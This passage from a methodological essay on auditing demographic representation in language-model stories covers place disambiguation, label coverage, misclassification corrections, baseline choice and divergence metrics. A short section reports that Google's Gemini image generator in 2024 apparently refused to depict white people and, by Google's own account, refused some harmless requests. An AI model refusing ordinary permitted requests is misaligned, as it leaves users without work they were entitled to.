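Many place names refer to more than one place. If a story mentions both Paris and Dallas, Paris is probably the one in Texas. When there are no such clues, a common fallback is to choose the largest place with that name. This is a sensible guess for one story, but over thousands of stories it will wrongly place characters from Paris, Texas, in France and characters from Birmingham, Alabama, in England. The auditor should count how many locations depend on the fallback and check whether the result changes without them.

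A story can also mention places other than its setting. If an engineer in Lagos remembers studying in Boston, the setting is Nigeria. Identifying the setting takes a human reader or a model judge, and requiring either to quote evidence is as useful here as it is for gender.

A made-up town in Ohio counts as the United States, but a fantasy kingdom belongs to no country and needs its own category, separate from stories with no location. Gazetteers can mislead because a name the model made up may also belong to a real town. For example, a story set in "Willow Creek" may have nothing to do with Willow Creek, California.

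Stories that imply a country without naming it are the hardest to classify. If the characters pay in dollars and worry about the senior prom, most readers will picture the United States. Leaving such stories out could understate how often the model uses its default country, since a writer has less reason to name a place readers will assume anyway. Counting them requires judgment, so the auditor should report one total for explicit settings and another that includes implied ones.

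### People whom the categories leave out

Most schemes handle non-binary characters badly. Gadhia and colleagues used only two genders because the labor statistics they compared against have only two. Mickel and colleagues had a non-binary category, but a text qualified only if it contained a term such as "non-binary" and used "they" and "their" more often than male and female words combined. Without such a term, a single "his" referring to the character's brother could cause the character to be classified as male, however often "they" appeared. Two of the three models had a non-binary share of 0% in every occupation, which may be partly due to the strict rule.

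"They" is hard to classify because it can refer to a non-binary person, someone whose gender the writer hasn't specified, or several people. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, considered 11 sets of pronouns, including newer ones such as "xe" and "ze". But when they counted the pronouns models gave to workers, they excluded singular "they" because models used it so often that it would have dominated the results. A better scheme would have separate categories for characters the text identifies as non-binary and those whose gender it leaves open. Names don't solve the problem, since raters in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* had trouble with non-binary names such as "Ocean".

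Fractional counting can't identify multiracial characters. When it counts a name as half White and half Black, the split expresses uncertainty about the character's race rather than mixed ancestry. The Florida file also merges Middle Eastern people into groups such as White, so Shieh and colleagues used a second dataset alongside it. These omissions matter more in some countries than in others. In the census figures that Zheng and colleagues compiled, people of two or more races are about 4% of the US population, while 45% of Brazilians are *pardo*, a category that largely covers people of mixed ancestry.

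### Reporting the texts without a label

Some texts will yield no label, however good the rules are. Zheng and colleagues call the share of texts that yield a label the mapped-output rate, and report it separately from the composition. An auditor who drops the unlabeled texts without saying so assumes they have the same composition as the labeled ones.

The lower the rate, the more the result could depend on that assumption. If a fraction r of the texts is readable and women make up a share p of the characters in them, women's share of all characters lies between r × p and r × p + (1 − r). If 70% of the readable characters are women, for example, the overall share could be from 56% to 76% at the 80.5% rate for GPT-3.5 in *More of the Same*, but only from 69% to 71% at the 98.2% rate for Llama 3.1.

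Sometimes the text gives a character no gender, even implicitly, and that is also a finding. In *Neutrality Bites*, 95% of the animals with a gender were masculine, but most of the animals had no gender, which the 95% figure alone would not show.

The reason for a missing label matters too. When Zheng and colleagues asked for race, they could match only 71.3% of the outputs from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to a census category. All the other outputs stated a race or ethnicity in terms that the matching rules did not cover, so the missing labels did not mean that the model had left race out.

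Low rates can also distort comparisons between models. For each combination of country, occupation and format, Zheng and colleagues required at least 20 readable texts out of 30 from each of the six models. For religion, 131 of 132 combinations met this threshold, but for race only 28 of 60 did, 12 of them from Canada. An average over those 28 provides little information about England and Wales, which contributed two.

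### Correcting for misclassification

Even the labels that an auditor does obtain contain errors, and these don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a classifier looks for stories set in Africa. Its sensitivity, the share of African stories that it labels correctly, is 0.95. Its specificity, the share of other stories that it correctly labels as not African, is 0.90. If the true share is t, the share that the classifier reports is:

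observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier labels 20% of stories as set in Africa, the true share is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.85, or about 12%. In 1,000 stories, about 118 are set in Africa, and the classifier correctly labels 112 of them. It also mislabels 88 of the other 882, for a total of 200. There are many false positives because most of the stories are set elsewhere.

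Sensitivity is another name for recall, but specificity is not the same as precision, so an auditor can't use the published precision of 0.905 as the specificity in the formula. In this example precision is 56%, since 112 of the 200 labels are right.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the classifier's error rates. If the auditor estimated the specificity of 0.90 from 100 hand-labeled stories set outside Africa, the margin of error is about six percentage points. With a specificity of 0.85, the corrected share would be 6%, and with 0.95 it would be 17%. At a specificity of 0.90, the formula gives a negative result whenever the uncorrected share is below 10%, which means that the estimated specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

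The hand-labeled texts should come from the same prompts as the audit, because texts with a stated gender are easier to classify. The auditor should check the error rates separately for each occupation or country. If a classifier tends to call unnamed mechanics men and unnamed nurses women, its errors may cancel out overall but still exaggerate the gender difference between the two jobs. A single correction for the whole sample won't remove that exaggeration.

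## Choosing the baseline

Zheng and colleagues asked six models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Someone who worries that stories teach girls to think of bosses as men might call that a success, but women are 33.0% of US chief executives, so someone who wants fictional executives to resemble real ones would call it a large error. Two other possible baselines are women's share of US residents (49.8%) and an equal split between the two genders (50%).

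All six models exceeded all three figures. The lowest result was 23 women out of 30, and a model whose true share was 50% would produce 23 or more about once in 400 tries. The choice of baseline changes the size of the error, which ranges from 27 points for the lowest model against an equal split to 67 points for the highest against the workforce. For other jobs, it can also change the direction. Women hold nearly nine in ten US nursing jobs, so a model that made 70% of its nurses women would have too few compared with the workforce but too many compared with an equal split.

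A baseline is any distribution that an auditor compares with the composition of a model's outputs. It becomes a target when the auditor argues that the outputs should match it for a stated use. Most audits report a gap from a baseline, and readers tend to treat that gap as a fault, but it is a fault only if there are good reasons to use the baseline as a target.

### Workforce, residents or equal shares

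The argument for using the current workforce as the baseline is accuracy. A company that tests scheduling software on invented nurses wants their demographic mix to match that of the nurses who will use it. Labor statistics also cover hundreds of occupations, so the auditor doesn't have to make up any numbers. The objection is that women's share of chief executives results from a combination of schooling, hiring, promotion, discrimination and personal choice, and the figure can't be used to determine which of these a story ought to reproduce. Van der Linden and colleagues compare their personas with labor statistics but treat the statistics as a description rather than an ideal, since a model that matched them could make existing inequities look natural.

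A resident-population baseline weights everyone in the country equally. It also sets the same target for every job, so half the generated nurses and half the generated engineers should be women. An obvious objection is that this ignores what the prompt says about the job.

Equal categories need no statistics at all, and they guarantee small groups a visible share. For gender they are almost the same as the resident population. For other attributes they are very different, as the population figures that Zheng and colleagues compiled show:

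| Group | Share of residents | Share under equal categories |
|---|---|---|
| Women, United States | 49.8% | 50% |
| White and not Hispanic, United States | 57.8% | 12.5% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, United States | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| Muslim, Egypt | 95.2% | 14.3% |
| Straight, United States (adults) | 94.3% | 25% |

An equal-shares baseline also depends on how a statistics office draws its categories. Canada's census data has 13 categories, seven of which are for people of Asian origin, such as Chinese, Filipino and Korean. Giving each category an equal share would therefore make 54% of fictional Canadians Asian. England and Wales have five broad categories, one of them Asian, so the figure there would be 20%. The actual Asian share of the population is about 17% in Canada and 9% in England and Wales.

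### Human writing and human expectations

Another option is to compare a model's text with human writing. If a model writes stories, other stories seem a fairer comparison than employment records. But human writing can be skewed too. Averaged over groups of professions, the Wikipedia sentences that Dhamala and colleagues used in *BOLD* had 2.29 male texts for every female one. GPT-2 had 3.18, and BERT, an older Google model, had 1.25. If Wikipedia were the target, BERT would be further from it than GPT-2, even though BERT's texts were closer to an even split.

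Human writing records whom authors have chosen to write about. Zheng and colleagues point out that a public's composition in its media can differ from its composition as a population, and that an auditor who adopts the media composition as a target commits to repeating past choices about whom to portray. That commitment needs its own defense, which is easiest to give when the purpose is to imitate a body of writing and hardest when the complaint is that the writing left people out.

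Human text is more useful for measuring variety. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* (2026) represents human responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measures how much of that region a model's outputs also cover. This requires no list of demographic groups. Models covered much less of the human range than a second set of human responses did. In Harry Potter fan fiction, they covered conventional writing better than irregular or community-specific writing. A low score shows that a model produces only part of the range that people write, but the method can't detect that a model omits a group if the human writers omitted it too.

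Readers' expectations could also serve as the baseline, because a story that matches them feels plausible. The best evidence on these expectations comes from a study of pictures, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015). The researchers asked Americans what share of workers in various occupations were women, and the true shares accounted for about 72% of the variation in the answers. A baseline of expectations would therefore be close to the workforce baseline, with some error added.

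The researchers also looked at the top 100 Google image results for each occupation in July 2013, and kept the 45 occupations for which they could label gender reliably. In an occupation where half the workers were women, we would expect about 45% of the images to show women. The images also slightly exaggerated the gender imbalance between occupations, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

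Kay and colleagues described three policies a search engine could follow. A stereotype policy accepts or increases the exaggeration, a reality policy matches labor statistics, and a balanced policy moves every occupation toward an even split. To learn the drawbacks of each, they showed participants sets of images with altered gender ratios. People rated a set as a better match for the occupation when the majority gender in the images was also the majority in the actual job. Optimizing for user ratings will therefore push a designer toward the stereotype.

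They then tested whether the images change beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in an occupation, waited two weeks, saw eight images with a manipulated gender ratio and estimated again. Going from a set with no women to a set with only women raised the estimate by about seven percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly five. At that rate, showing a viewer a set of executives that is 50% women instead of 33% would raise their estimate by just over one point.

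The effect was small and was measured immediately after a single viewing. Repeated exposure might have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test that or measure whether anyone's career plans changed. It does show that the arguments for reality and for balance both rely on images shifting beliefs. If images do this, matching reality makes people better informed about who does a job now, while balance makes the job look more open than it is, which may be what its supporters want.

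Equal numbers can also come with worse portrayals. Many of the images of female construction workers were sexualized caricatures, so a search engine that showed more of them would have improved little besides the ratio. Kay and colleagues did not endorse any of the three policies. Munson said in a University of Washington news release (2015) that he would feel better if designers were at least "making conscious choices" about them.

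### Floors, corrections and no target

An auditor who is mainly concerned about groups being left out could set a minimum share for each group, such as 5% of characters. A minimum is easier to defend than an exact share, and it catches a model that never writes about some group. But many different distributions meet the minimum, and a developer has to pick one.

A 5% minimum for each racial category leaves open how much each of the larger categories should shrink. In the US census figures, four of the eight categories are below 5%, and together they make up 5.5% of the population. Raising each to 5% brings them to 20%, so the other four must give up 14.5 points. If these all come from White characters, the White share falls from 57.8% to 43.3%. If the four larger categories shrink in proportion, the White share falls only to 48.9%, but the Black share also falls, from 12.1% to 10.2%, even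 though the rule is meant to protect minorities.

Some people want to go further and show marginalized groups more often than their population share, to make up for past exclusion. Zheng and colleagues write such a corrective target as

corrected share of group a = wₐ × pₐ / (sum of w × p over all groups)

where p is a group's population share and w is its weight. To raise a group from 10% to 30% while leaving every other weight at 1, its weight has to be about 3.9. The formula is simple, but nothing in the idea of correction says why the weight should be 3.9 and not 2. Nor does it say which groups qualify. A small group is not necessarily disadvantaged, and a large one can be shut out of institutions. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose corrective targets. They ask anyone proposing one to specify who benefits, by how much and at whose expense, and to justify the answers.

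The last option is to set no target and report only how many groups appear and how concentrated the outputs are. An auditor can then show that a model returns a woman in 30 out of 30 requests for a chief executive, which is informative whatever share one thinks is right, but cannot say whether 77% is better or worse than 33%. Treating more variety as better introduces a target, because the most varied distribution has equal shares for every category.

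### Which countries stories should be set in

The disagreement is larger for places. When the prompt doesn't name a country, the auditor might compare the settings with the world's population, the speakers of the prompt's language, the system's users or an equal share for each country. The table gives approximate shares for two countries when the prompt is in English.

| Baseline | United States | India |
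|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each UN member | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| World population | 4% | 18% |
| Everyone who speaks English | 20% | 10% |
| Native speakers of English | 60% | under 1% |

If a model set 20% of its English stories in the United States, that would be about 40 times the country's share if all countries were represented equally, five times its share of the world's population, and a third of its share of native English speakers. Estimates of the number of English speakers are rough and vary widely for India in particular, but no plausible revision would close the gaps between these baselines.

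A baseline of world population gives every person equal weight, so it is the natural choice for anyone who thinks of a model as a source of stories for people everywhere. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for the needs of particular readers. A teacher in Leeds who asks for word problems about shopping may not want more than a third of them to be set in India and China, as this baseline would require.

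A language baseline fits such readers better. It also changes with the language, so about four in five stories in Portuguese would be set in Brazil. But many people use English with a model because it is the language of their work or schooling, or because the model performs better in it. Zheng and colleagues note that writing a prompt in English does not by itself show whom the output should represent. Under a language baseline, a country whose people mostly speak languages with little written text could also be absent from the stories that most of the world reads without that counting as skew.

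A company has good reason to use its system's users as the baseline, because they are the people who will read the stories. But outside auditors rarely have the necessary user data. A user baseline also reflects every limit on access. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so under a strict user baseline almost none of ChatGPT's stories would be set there, although about 17% of the world's people live in China.

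Giving every country an equal share of stories would make small nations visible. Africa has 54 of the 193 UN members, so it would get 28% of the stories, compared with about 19% by population. But a resident of Tuvalu, which has around 10,000 people, would count for more than 100,000 times as much as a resident of India. This baseline also depends on how borders are drawn, just as others depend on how census categories are drawn. When Yugoslavia broke up, its territory's share of the stories would have risen sixfold as its successors joined the UN.

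For a general assistant, world population works best as a baseline when the comparison is by region, since this can show that a continent is nearly missing. The user population is a better baseline for a product with a known audience.

### From a population figure to a target

Zheng and colleagues try to settle which baseline to use for prompts that name both a job and a country. They argue that an auditor must make four commitments before using any statistic as a target.

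The auditor first states what the model distributes and why that distribution is being assessed. The executives are fictional, so over many stories set in the United States, the model distributes the chance to appear as an executive. Zheng and colleagues assess this for stories meant as a general depiction of present-day society, excluding historical scenes, writing for a particular audience and simulations of a workforce. They count each character once.

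The auditor must then decide whose representation matters. This means naming a population, saying what makes someone a member, and defending the relevance of that membership to the stated use. Having good data on a population does not justify choosing it. Zheng and colleagues accept a country's residents because the prompt names the country as the society the story depicts, and treating some of its people as unfit for a role needs a justification. They reject current job-holders because membership in that group depends on having obtained the job, and the stated use doesn't ask the model to reproduce who did. They would accept job-holders if the declared aim were to simulate the workforce.

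The auditor then decides how much each member counts. Zheng and colleagues give all residents equal weight unless someone defends a reason to do otherwise. If a country has N residents and Nₐ of them belong to group a, then

target share of group a = Nₐ / N

The formula does not include occupation, so the target for women is 49.8% for American executives, nurses and cleaners alike. Splitting a group in two leaves the combined target unchanged, which avoids the problem with Canada's categories.

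Finally, the auditor needs data for the baseline. Zheng and colleagues use censuses and surveys of residents and make no comparison where they lack a suitable source. Of their 12 countries and territories, 11 had usable figures for religion, six for sexual orientation and five for race.

These steps produce a target and a distance from it. Calling that distance unfair takes two more premises, which Zheng and colleagues call bridges. Premise A is that a composition is unfair to the extent that it departs from the target that would survive consideration of every candidate target and argument. Premise B is that the measured distance is close to the distance from that ideal target. Premise B requires that a finite sample represent the model's long-run behavior, that census figures represent the public, and that the few arguments examined represent all possible arguments. Generating more stories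 improves only the sample. Zheng and colleagues do not establish the last condition, so they report divergence from a target without judging whether it is unfair.

### Where a critic could disagree

Zheng and colleagues conclude that generated text doesn't have to match the workforce largely because the use they chose at the start excludes fidelity to it. Many people who type "a CEO in the United States" probably want a plausible American executive, and a critic could reasonably say that a story about a job represents the people who do it. Zheng and colleagues concede that the wording of the prompt doesn't require their reading, which they adopt as a premise.

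The two baselines also can't be distinguished by whether history shaped them. Hiring and discrimination shape the workforce, but borders, immigration law and census practice shape the resident population, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. They base their distinction on what the prompt depicts, so someone who reads the prompt differently can reject the distinction without making a factual error.

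Giving every job the same target also leads to odd results outside the six jobs they tested. Jews are 1.7% of US residents and Christians 64%, so the formula would make most American rabbis Christian. About a fifth of US residents are children, so it would also make a fifth of chief executives children. Zheng and colleagues allow exceptions that someone can justify, and a rabbi's religion is an easy case. But each exception brings facts about the job back into the target, so a critic can ask why the pool of people qualified to be engineers shouldn't count as well. Zheng and colleagues fairly say that such a target would need a separate defense, but this means that the same target for every job is only a starting point.

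Someone could accept the target and still reject premise A, because the premise ranks models only by the composition of the characters whose identity can be determined from the text. Two models can tie even though one hardly ever mentions the attribute, and a model can match the census perfectly while giving every minority character the same stereotyped story.

Even if these objections hold, an auditor who compares fiction with labor statistics or the census should explain why fiction ought to match that baseline.

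### How much the choice changes the scores

Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark AP-Bench on this argument. It contains 51,840 English texts written by six models about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, chief executives and cleaners in 12 places, including Brazil, Nigeria, and England and Wales. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

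The main results are for elicited composition, because the prompts required the model to state the character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. The table gives the range across the six models, first for divergence from the resident population and then for the average change in score when the baseline is equal categories instead.

| Attribute | Divergence from residents | Average change after the swap |
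|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.380–0.599 | 0.135–0.217 |
| Religion | 0.231–0.344 | 0.287–0.410 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.776–0.933 | 0.411–0.488 |
| All three | 0.508–0.606 | 0.279–0.355 |

Chance can't explain the divergence, since a model that matched the population exactly would have scored no more than about 0.033 with samples of this size. Sexual orientation accounts for much of the divergence. Between 94% and 98% of people in the reference surveys are straight, so scores this high are possible only if most of the characters were not straight. Asking a model to state a character's sexual orientation may itself prompt it to pick an unusual one. Without sexual orientation, the average score for the other two attributes would range from about 0.31 to 0.46.

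The change after the swap is the average absolute change across cells, each of which combines one attribute, place, job and text format. The overall scores moved much less, falling by 0.04 to 0.07, because increases in some cells offset decreases in others. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max changed rank, trading places at the bottom. The baseline matters most for judging whether a particular group is over- or underrepresented in a particular setting. With a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the swap would have reversed the result for 13% to 40% of cells, depending on the model and the mark.

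Equal categories are an extreme alternative, and Zheng and colleagues don't defend them as a target. They also tried workforce shares as a baseline, using US stories whose prompts did not ask for gender. The average divergence rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, but the score for a single job typically moved by 0.14 to 0.17. For example, switching from population to workforce shares greatly lowers the divergence for a set of stories in which every nurse is a woman, and greatly raises it for a set in which every engineer is a woman.

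### Applying one target to every prompt

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator gave users pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to depict white people (Gizmodo, 2024). This can happen when a developer pursues variety without limiting where it applies. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

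Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the system to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model also became too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

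Raghavan treats the system's users as the relevant public, which is sensible for a picture of someone walking a dog. A request for a German soldier in 1943 has a different purpose, so the relevant population is the historical army. The correction also turned a distributional problem into individual errors. An excess of white football players is visible only across many pictures, but one picture of a Black Nazi soldier can be wrong by itself. The episode is a reason to choose a target to suit the use, but it gives little support to the view that developers should leave defaults alone.

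Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose letting users set the target. In their system for image generators, a user can ask for equal shares, shares based on statistics or a distribution of their own. A language model looks up the statistics, cites sources and gives a confidence level. The system then divides the images among more specific prompts in the target proportions. Nizam and Davis decline to say which target is correct, but they want the choice to be visible so that others can dispute it and check whether the images match it.

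This works for users who know what distribution they want. Most people who ask for a picture of a doctor will never open a menu of distributions, so the developer still has to choose a default. When the system can't find reliable statistics, for example for "a smiling person", it gives each of six skin tones an equal share unless the user specifies otherwise. This is an equal-category target, so it depends on how the categories are defined.

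If several baselines are defensible for the stated use, an auditor should report the gap from each, so that readers can see how the choice affects the result. For example, if a model makes 77% of its American chief executives women, that share is 27 points above both an equal split and the share of women among US residents, and 44 points above the share of women among current chief executives.

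## Scoring the gap

Different formulas for the gap between a composition and a baseline give very different numbers. Suppose 90% of the chief executives in a model's stories are women. The table scores that share against two baselines, using base-2 logarithms.

| Measure | Equal split | Workforce that is 33% women |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | +40 | +57 |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.57 |
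| KL(model ‖ baseline) | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| KL(baseline ‖ model) | 0.74 | 1.36 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.15 | 0.27 |

### Distances from a baseline

The percentage-point difference is the model's share of a category minus the baseline share. It is the only measure in the table with a sign, so only it can distinguish too many women from too few. But it doesn't account for the size of the group. A nine-point drop could take a group from 58% of characters to 49%, which few readers would notice, or from 12% to 3%, which removes three quarters of it.

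Total variation distance combines the differences for all categories into one number. If the model's share of category i is pᵢ and the baseline share is qᵢ, then

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result is the smallest fraction of the outputs that would have to change category to match the baseline. A score of 0.40 means that 40 of every 100 chief executives in the outputs would have to change. The maximum score depends on the baseline and the number of categories. A model that always returns the same category scores 0.50 against an equal split of two categories and 0.875 against an equal split of eight, so an auditor can't use these scores to compare gender skew with racial skew.

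*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark known as HELM, used this formula to measure how evenly models mention demographic groups. Its baseline was an equal split, although the software allowed others. In its worked example, four generated sentences contain five male words and two female words, so the score is ½ × (|5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½|) = 0.214. Because HELM counts words rather than people, a mathematician who leaves "his" door open so "he" can get back in counts twice. Counting people would give four men and two women, and a score of 0.17.

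Later work kept the formula but let researchers choose the baseline. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) defines bias as divergence from a stated baseline, with the equal split as a special case. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package, lets the user supply the baseline for HELM's measure. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) compares summaries with the articles they summarize. If 70% of the gendered words are male in both the articles and the summaries, the summaries score 0 on this comparison and 0.20 on HELM's measure.

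Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of shares instead of differences:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Swapping P and Q changes the result, as the table shows, so a report has to state the order. Small gaps also produce tiny scores, because KL grows roughly with the square of the gap. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compared a dataset that was half male with a population that was 51.2% male and got 0.0003, while total variation would give 0.012. For traits without reliable population figures, such as age, the survey used equal shares instead, so its gender and age scores use different kinds of baseline.

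KL(baseline ‖ model) is infinite if the model never returns a category that the baseline contains. A common remedy is to add a constant to every count, and *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyzes the error of this method. The choice of constant can determine the score. If all 30 characters are women and the baseline is an equal split, adding 0.5 to each count gives 2.0 bits and adding 1 gives 1.5 bits.

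Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

JSD = ½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M)

For 90% women against an equal split, M is 70% women. The two KL terms are 0.168 and 0.126, which average 0.147. Swapping the two distributions does not change the result, and with base-2 logarithms it always lies between 0 and 1.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is not proportional to the gap, so it can't be read as a percentage. Against a 50% baseline, a model with 70% women has half the gap of one with 90%, but its score is 0.03, about a fifth as large. The measure also gives more weight than total variation does to a group disappearing. Total variation is 0.10 whether a group falls from 50% to 40% or from 10% to nothing, while Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.007 in the first case and 0.052 in the second.

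Software conventions can change the number as well. With natural logarithms, 0.147 becomes 0.10. Some packages return the square root, which is 0.38 in base 2.

### Concentration and rank order

Two other measures describe how concentrated the outputs are in one category, and neither needs a baseline. The simpler one is the share of outputs in the most common category, which is 90% in the example. It doesn't measure how the other 10% are distributed, and they could all belong to one category or be spread over five.

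Entropy takes every category into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when every output falls in one category and reaches its maximum when all categories are equally common. The maximum is 1 for two categories and 2 for four. Outputs that are 90% women have an entropy of 0.47, compared with 0.91 for the workforce that is 33% women. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of categories, so outputs with an entropy of 3 are as varied as outputs spread evenly over eight countries.

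Entropy does not depend on which category has which share. A model that made 67% of its chief executives women would have the same entropy as a workforce in which 67% of chief executives are men. Auditors can use entropy to show that a model's characters are less varied than the workforce, but they need a signed measure to show which group the model overrepresents.

Rank correlation ignores the overall level and asks whether the model puts occupations in the same order as the baseline, from most male to most female. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, used Kendall's tau for 106 occupations:

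τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Google's Gemma 2 9B had a tau of 0.61 against US labor statistics. Ignoring ties, that means it ordered about 81% of occupation pairs the same way, even though the share of men in its stories averaged 28 percentage points below the workforce figures. Ties matter when outputs are very concentrated. If a model makes every nurse, librarian and teacher a woman, those jobs are tied, and the auditor should say which version of tau they used to handle the ties.

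### What averages cancel

An audit of many occupations usually reports an average gap. Suppose a model writes 100% of nurses as women, when the real figure is 88%, and 0% of truck drivers as women, when the real figure is 8%. The gaps are +12 and −8 points, and their average is +2. The model exaggerates both stereotypes, but the average makes it look nearly accurate.

The signed average equals the model's average share minus the baseline's average share, so it can't show how well the model fits the baseline's pattern across jobs. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared ten models with both labor statistics and people's ratings of how male each job seems. Switching from the statistics to the ratings moved every model's average gap by the same 5.4 points, the difference between the two baselines' averages. They needed rank correlation to find out which baseline the models' ordering of jobs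 resembled more.

Averaging the absolute gaps keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling and gives 10 points for the nurses and truck drivers. But a model with 76% women among nurses and 16% among truck drivers would also score 10, even though its output weakens both stereotypes.

A model's score also depends on how the results are weighted. Zheng and colleagues averaged Jensen–Shannon scores within each country, then over countries, and finally over race, religion and sexual orientation, giving each attribute equal weight. Weighting all 228 combinations of attribute, country, job and format equally would have lowered each model's score by 0.05 to 0.09. Religion accounts for 131 of the combinations, and the models came closest to the baseline on that attribute.

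### Separating shift from exaggeration

A regression can distinguish a model that adds women everywhere from one that widens the differences between jobs. Kay and colleagues made this distinction for image search results in 2015, and van der Linden and colleagues applied it to language models. The idea is easiest to see with a straight line:

model share = a + s × (workforce share − c)

Here c is a centering point that the auditor chooses, and a is the line's value at that point. The shift is a − c, the gap at the centering point. The slope, s, measures how much differences between occupations are exaggerated. At a slope of 1 they are as large as in the workforce, above 1 they are larger, and below 1 they are smaller.

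The workforce shares for nurses and truck drivers differ by 80 points and one model's shares differ by 100, so its slope is 1.25. The slope for the model with shares of 76% and 16% is 0.75. The regression therefore distinguishes between two models that had the same average absolute gap.

The slope of a straight line doesn't depend on the centering point, but the shift does. For the line with a slope of 1.25:

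| Centering point (women's share of the workforce) | Model's share on the line | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | −10 points |
| 36% | 35% | −1 point |
| 48% | 50% | +2 points |
| 88% | 100% | +12 points |

An auditor could report that the model underrepresents or overrepresents women, depending on where the regression line is centered. Without centering, the shift describes a hypothetical occupation with no women, which is rarely of interest. Van der Linden and colleagues centered each regression at the group's median workforce share, about 36% for women, so that the shift would describe a typical occupation in their data.

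A straight line can also predict impossible shares, such as −10%. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting an S-shaped curve. If m is the model's share and b the workforce share, then

log(m / (1 − m)) = α + β × (b − c)

with natural logarithms. For women in GPT-4's personas, van der Linden and colleagues estimated α at −0.13 and β at 14.9. At the centering point, the curve's value is 1 / (1 + e^0.13), or about 47%. Subtracting the workforce's 36% gives the published shift of +10.7 points. In an occupation that is 20% women, however, the same curve predicts 7.5%, a gap of −12.5 points. "GPT-4 overrepresents women by 11 points" is therefore true of the middle of the curve and false of much of its lower end.

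The published p-values are consistent with tests of whether α is 0 and whether β is 1, but neither value means that the model matches the workforce. An α of 0 means that the fitted share for the median occupation is 50%, whereas the value that matches the workforce is about −0.58. Because b enters the equation as a share, a model that copied the workforce exactly would have a β of at least 4. An auditor can make 1 the right value for β by using the log odds of the workforce share, log(b / (1 − b)), as the predictor.

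The standard errors also measure different kinds of uncertainty. For GPT-4's α, the ordinary regression gives a standard error of 0.226, and the robust regression that van der Linden and colleagues used for their main results gives 0.006. The robust figure appears to reflect mainly the number of personas, since it is about four times as large for DeepSeek, which supplied a tenth as many. It indicates how little the curve would move if the researchers generated new personas for the same 41 occupations. The ordinary figure also reflects how widely the occupations scatter around the curve, so it is the better guide to how the results might change with a different selection of occupations. It gives a 95% interval for the shift of roughly 0 to +22 points.

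### When every worker in a job has the same gender

The slope has a different meaning if a model gives nearly every worker in an occupation the same gender, as van der Linden and colleagues found for most model-job combinations. Each job is then close to 0% or 100% women in its output, so the curve becomes a step. A steep slope shows that the model switches from men to women at a consistent point in the workforce figures. GPT-4's curve crosses 50% at occupations that are about 37% women, so the shift mostly reflects where the switch happens.

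If a model generated only men for jobs where women's share of the workforce is below some threshold, and only women for jobs above it, the estimated slope β would grow without limit. If it instead picked one gender per job at random, the slope would be near zero, which would look like less stereotyping even though everyone generated for a given job had the same gender. A low slope can also mean that a group is almost absent from every job, which is how van der Linden and colleagues interpret their result for Black workers. The auditor should report the share of the most common category, or the entropy, alongside the slope to rule out these explanations.

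Temperature also affects the slope. In the simple case where one token decides the character's gender, halving the temperature doubles both α and β. The curve gets steeper but still crosses 50% at the same point, so two auditors who sample the same model at different temperatures could report different amounts of exaggeration.

### Scores from small samples

Chance departures from the baseline raise a divergence, just as they raised Lum and colleagues' neutrality scores, so even a model that matches the baseline exactly has an expected score above zero. For Jensen–Shannon divergence in base 2, with k categories and n readable texts, it is approximately

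(k − 1) / (8 × n × ln 2)

With 30 texts, a model that matched both baselines perfectly would still score 0.006 on average for two genders and 0.042 for eight racial groups, so it would seem more biased on race than on gender. A model with 30 readable texts would also look worse than an identical one with 300.

Entropy is biased in the other direction. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, give the standard result that the entropy of a sample of n items across k categories is too low by about (k − 1) / (2n) on average, in natural-log units. Small samples therefore make a model look more concentrated than it is. In their simulations with 1,024 to 16,384 equally likely categories, the shortfall grew with the number of categories.

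Both formulas assume that every category is common enough to turn up several times. When some are rare, simulation is more reliable:

1. For each combination of prompt and attribute, draw as many random categories from the baseline as there were readable texts.
2. Score the simulated data with the same formula, and average the scores in the same way as the real ones.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and compare the real score with the simulated ones.

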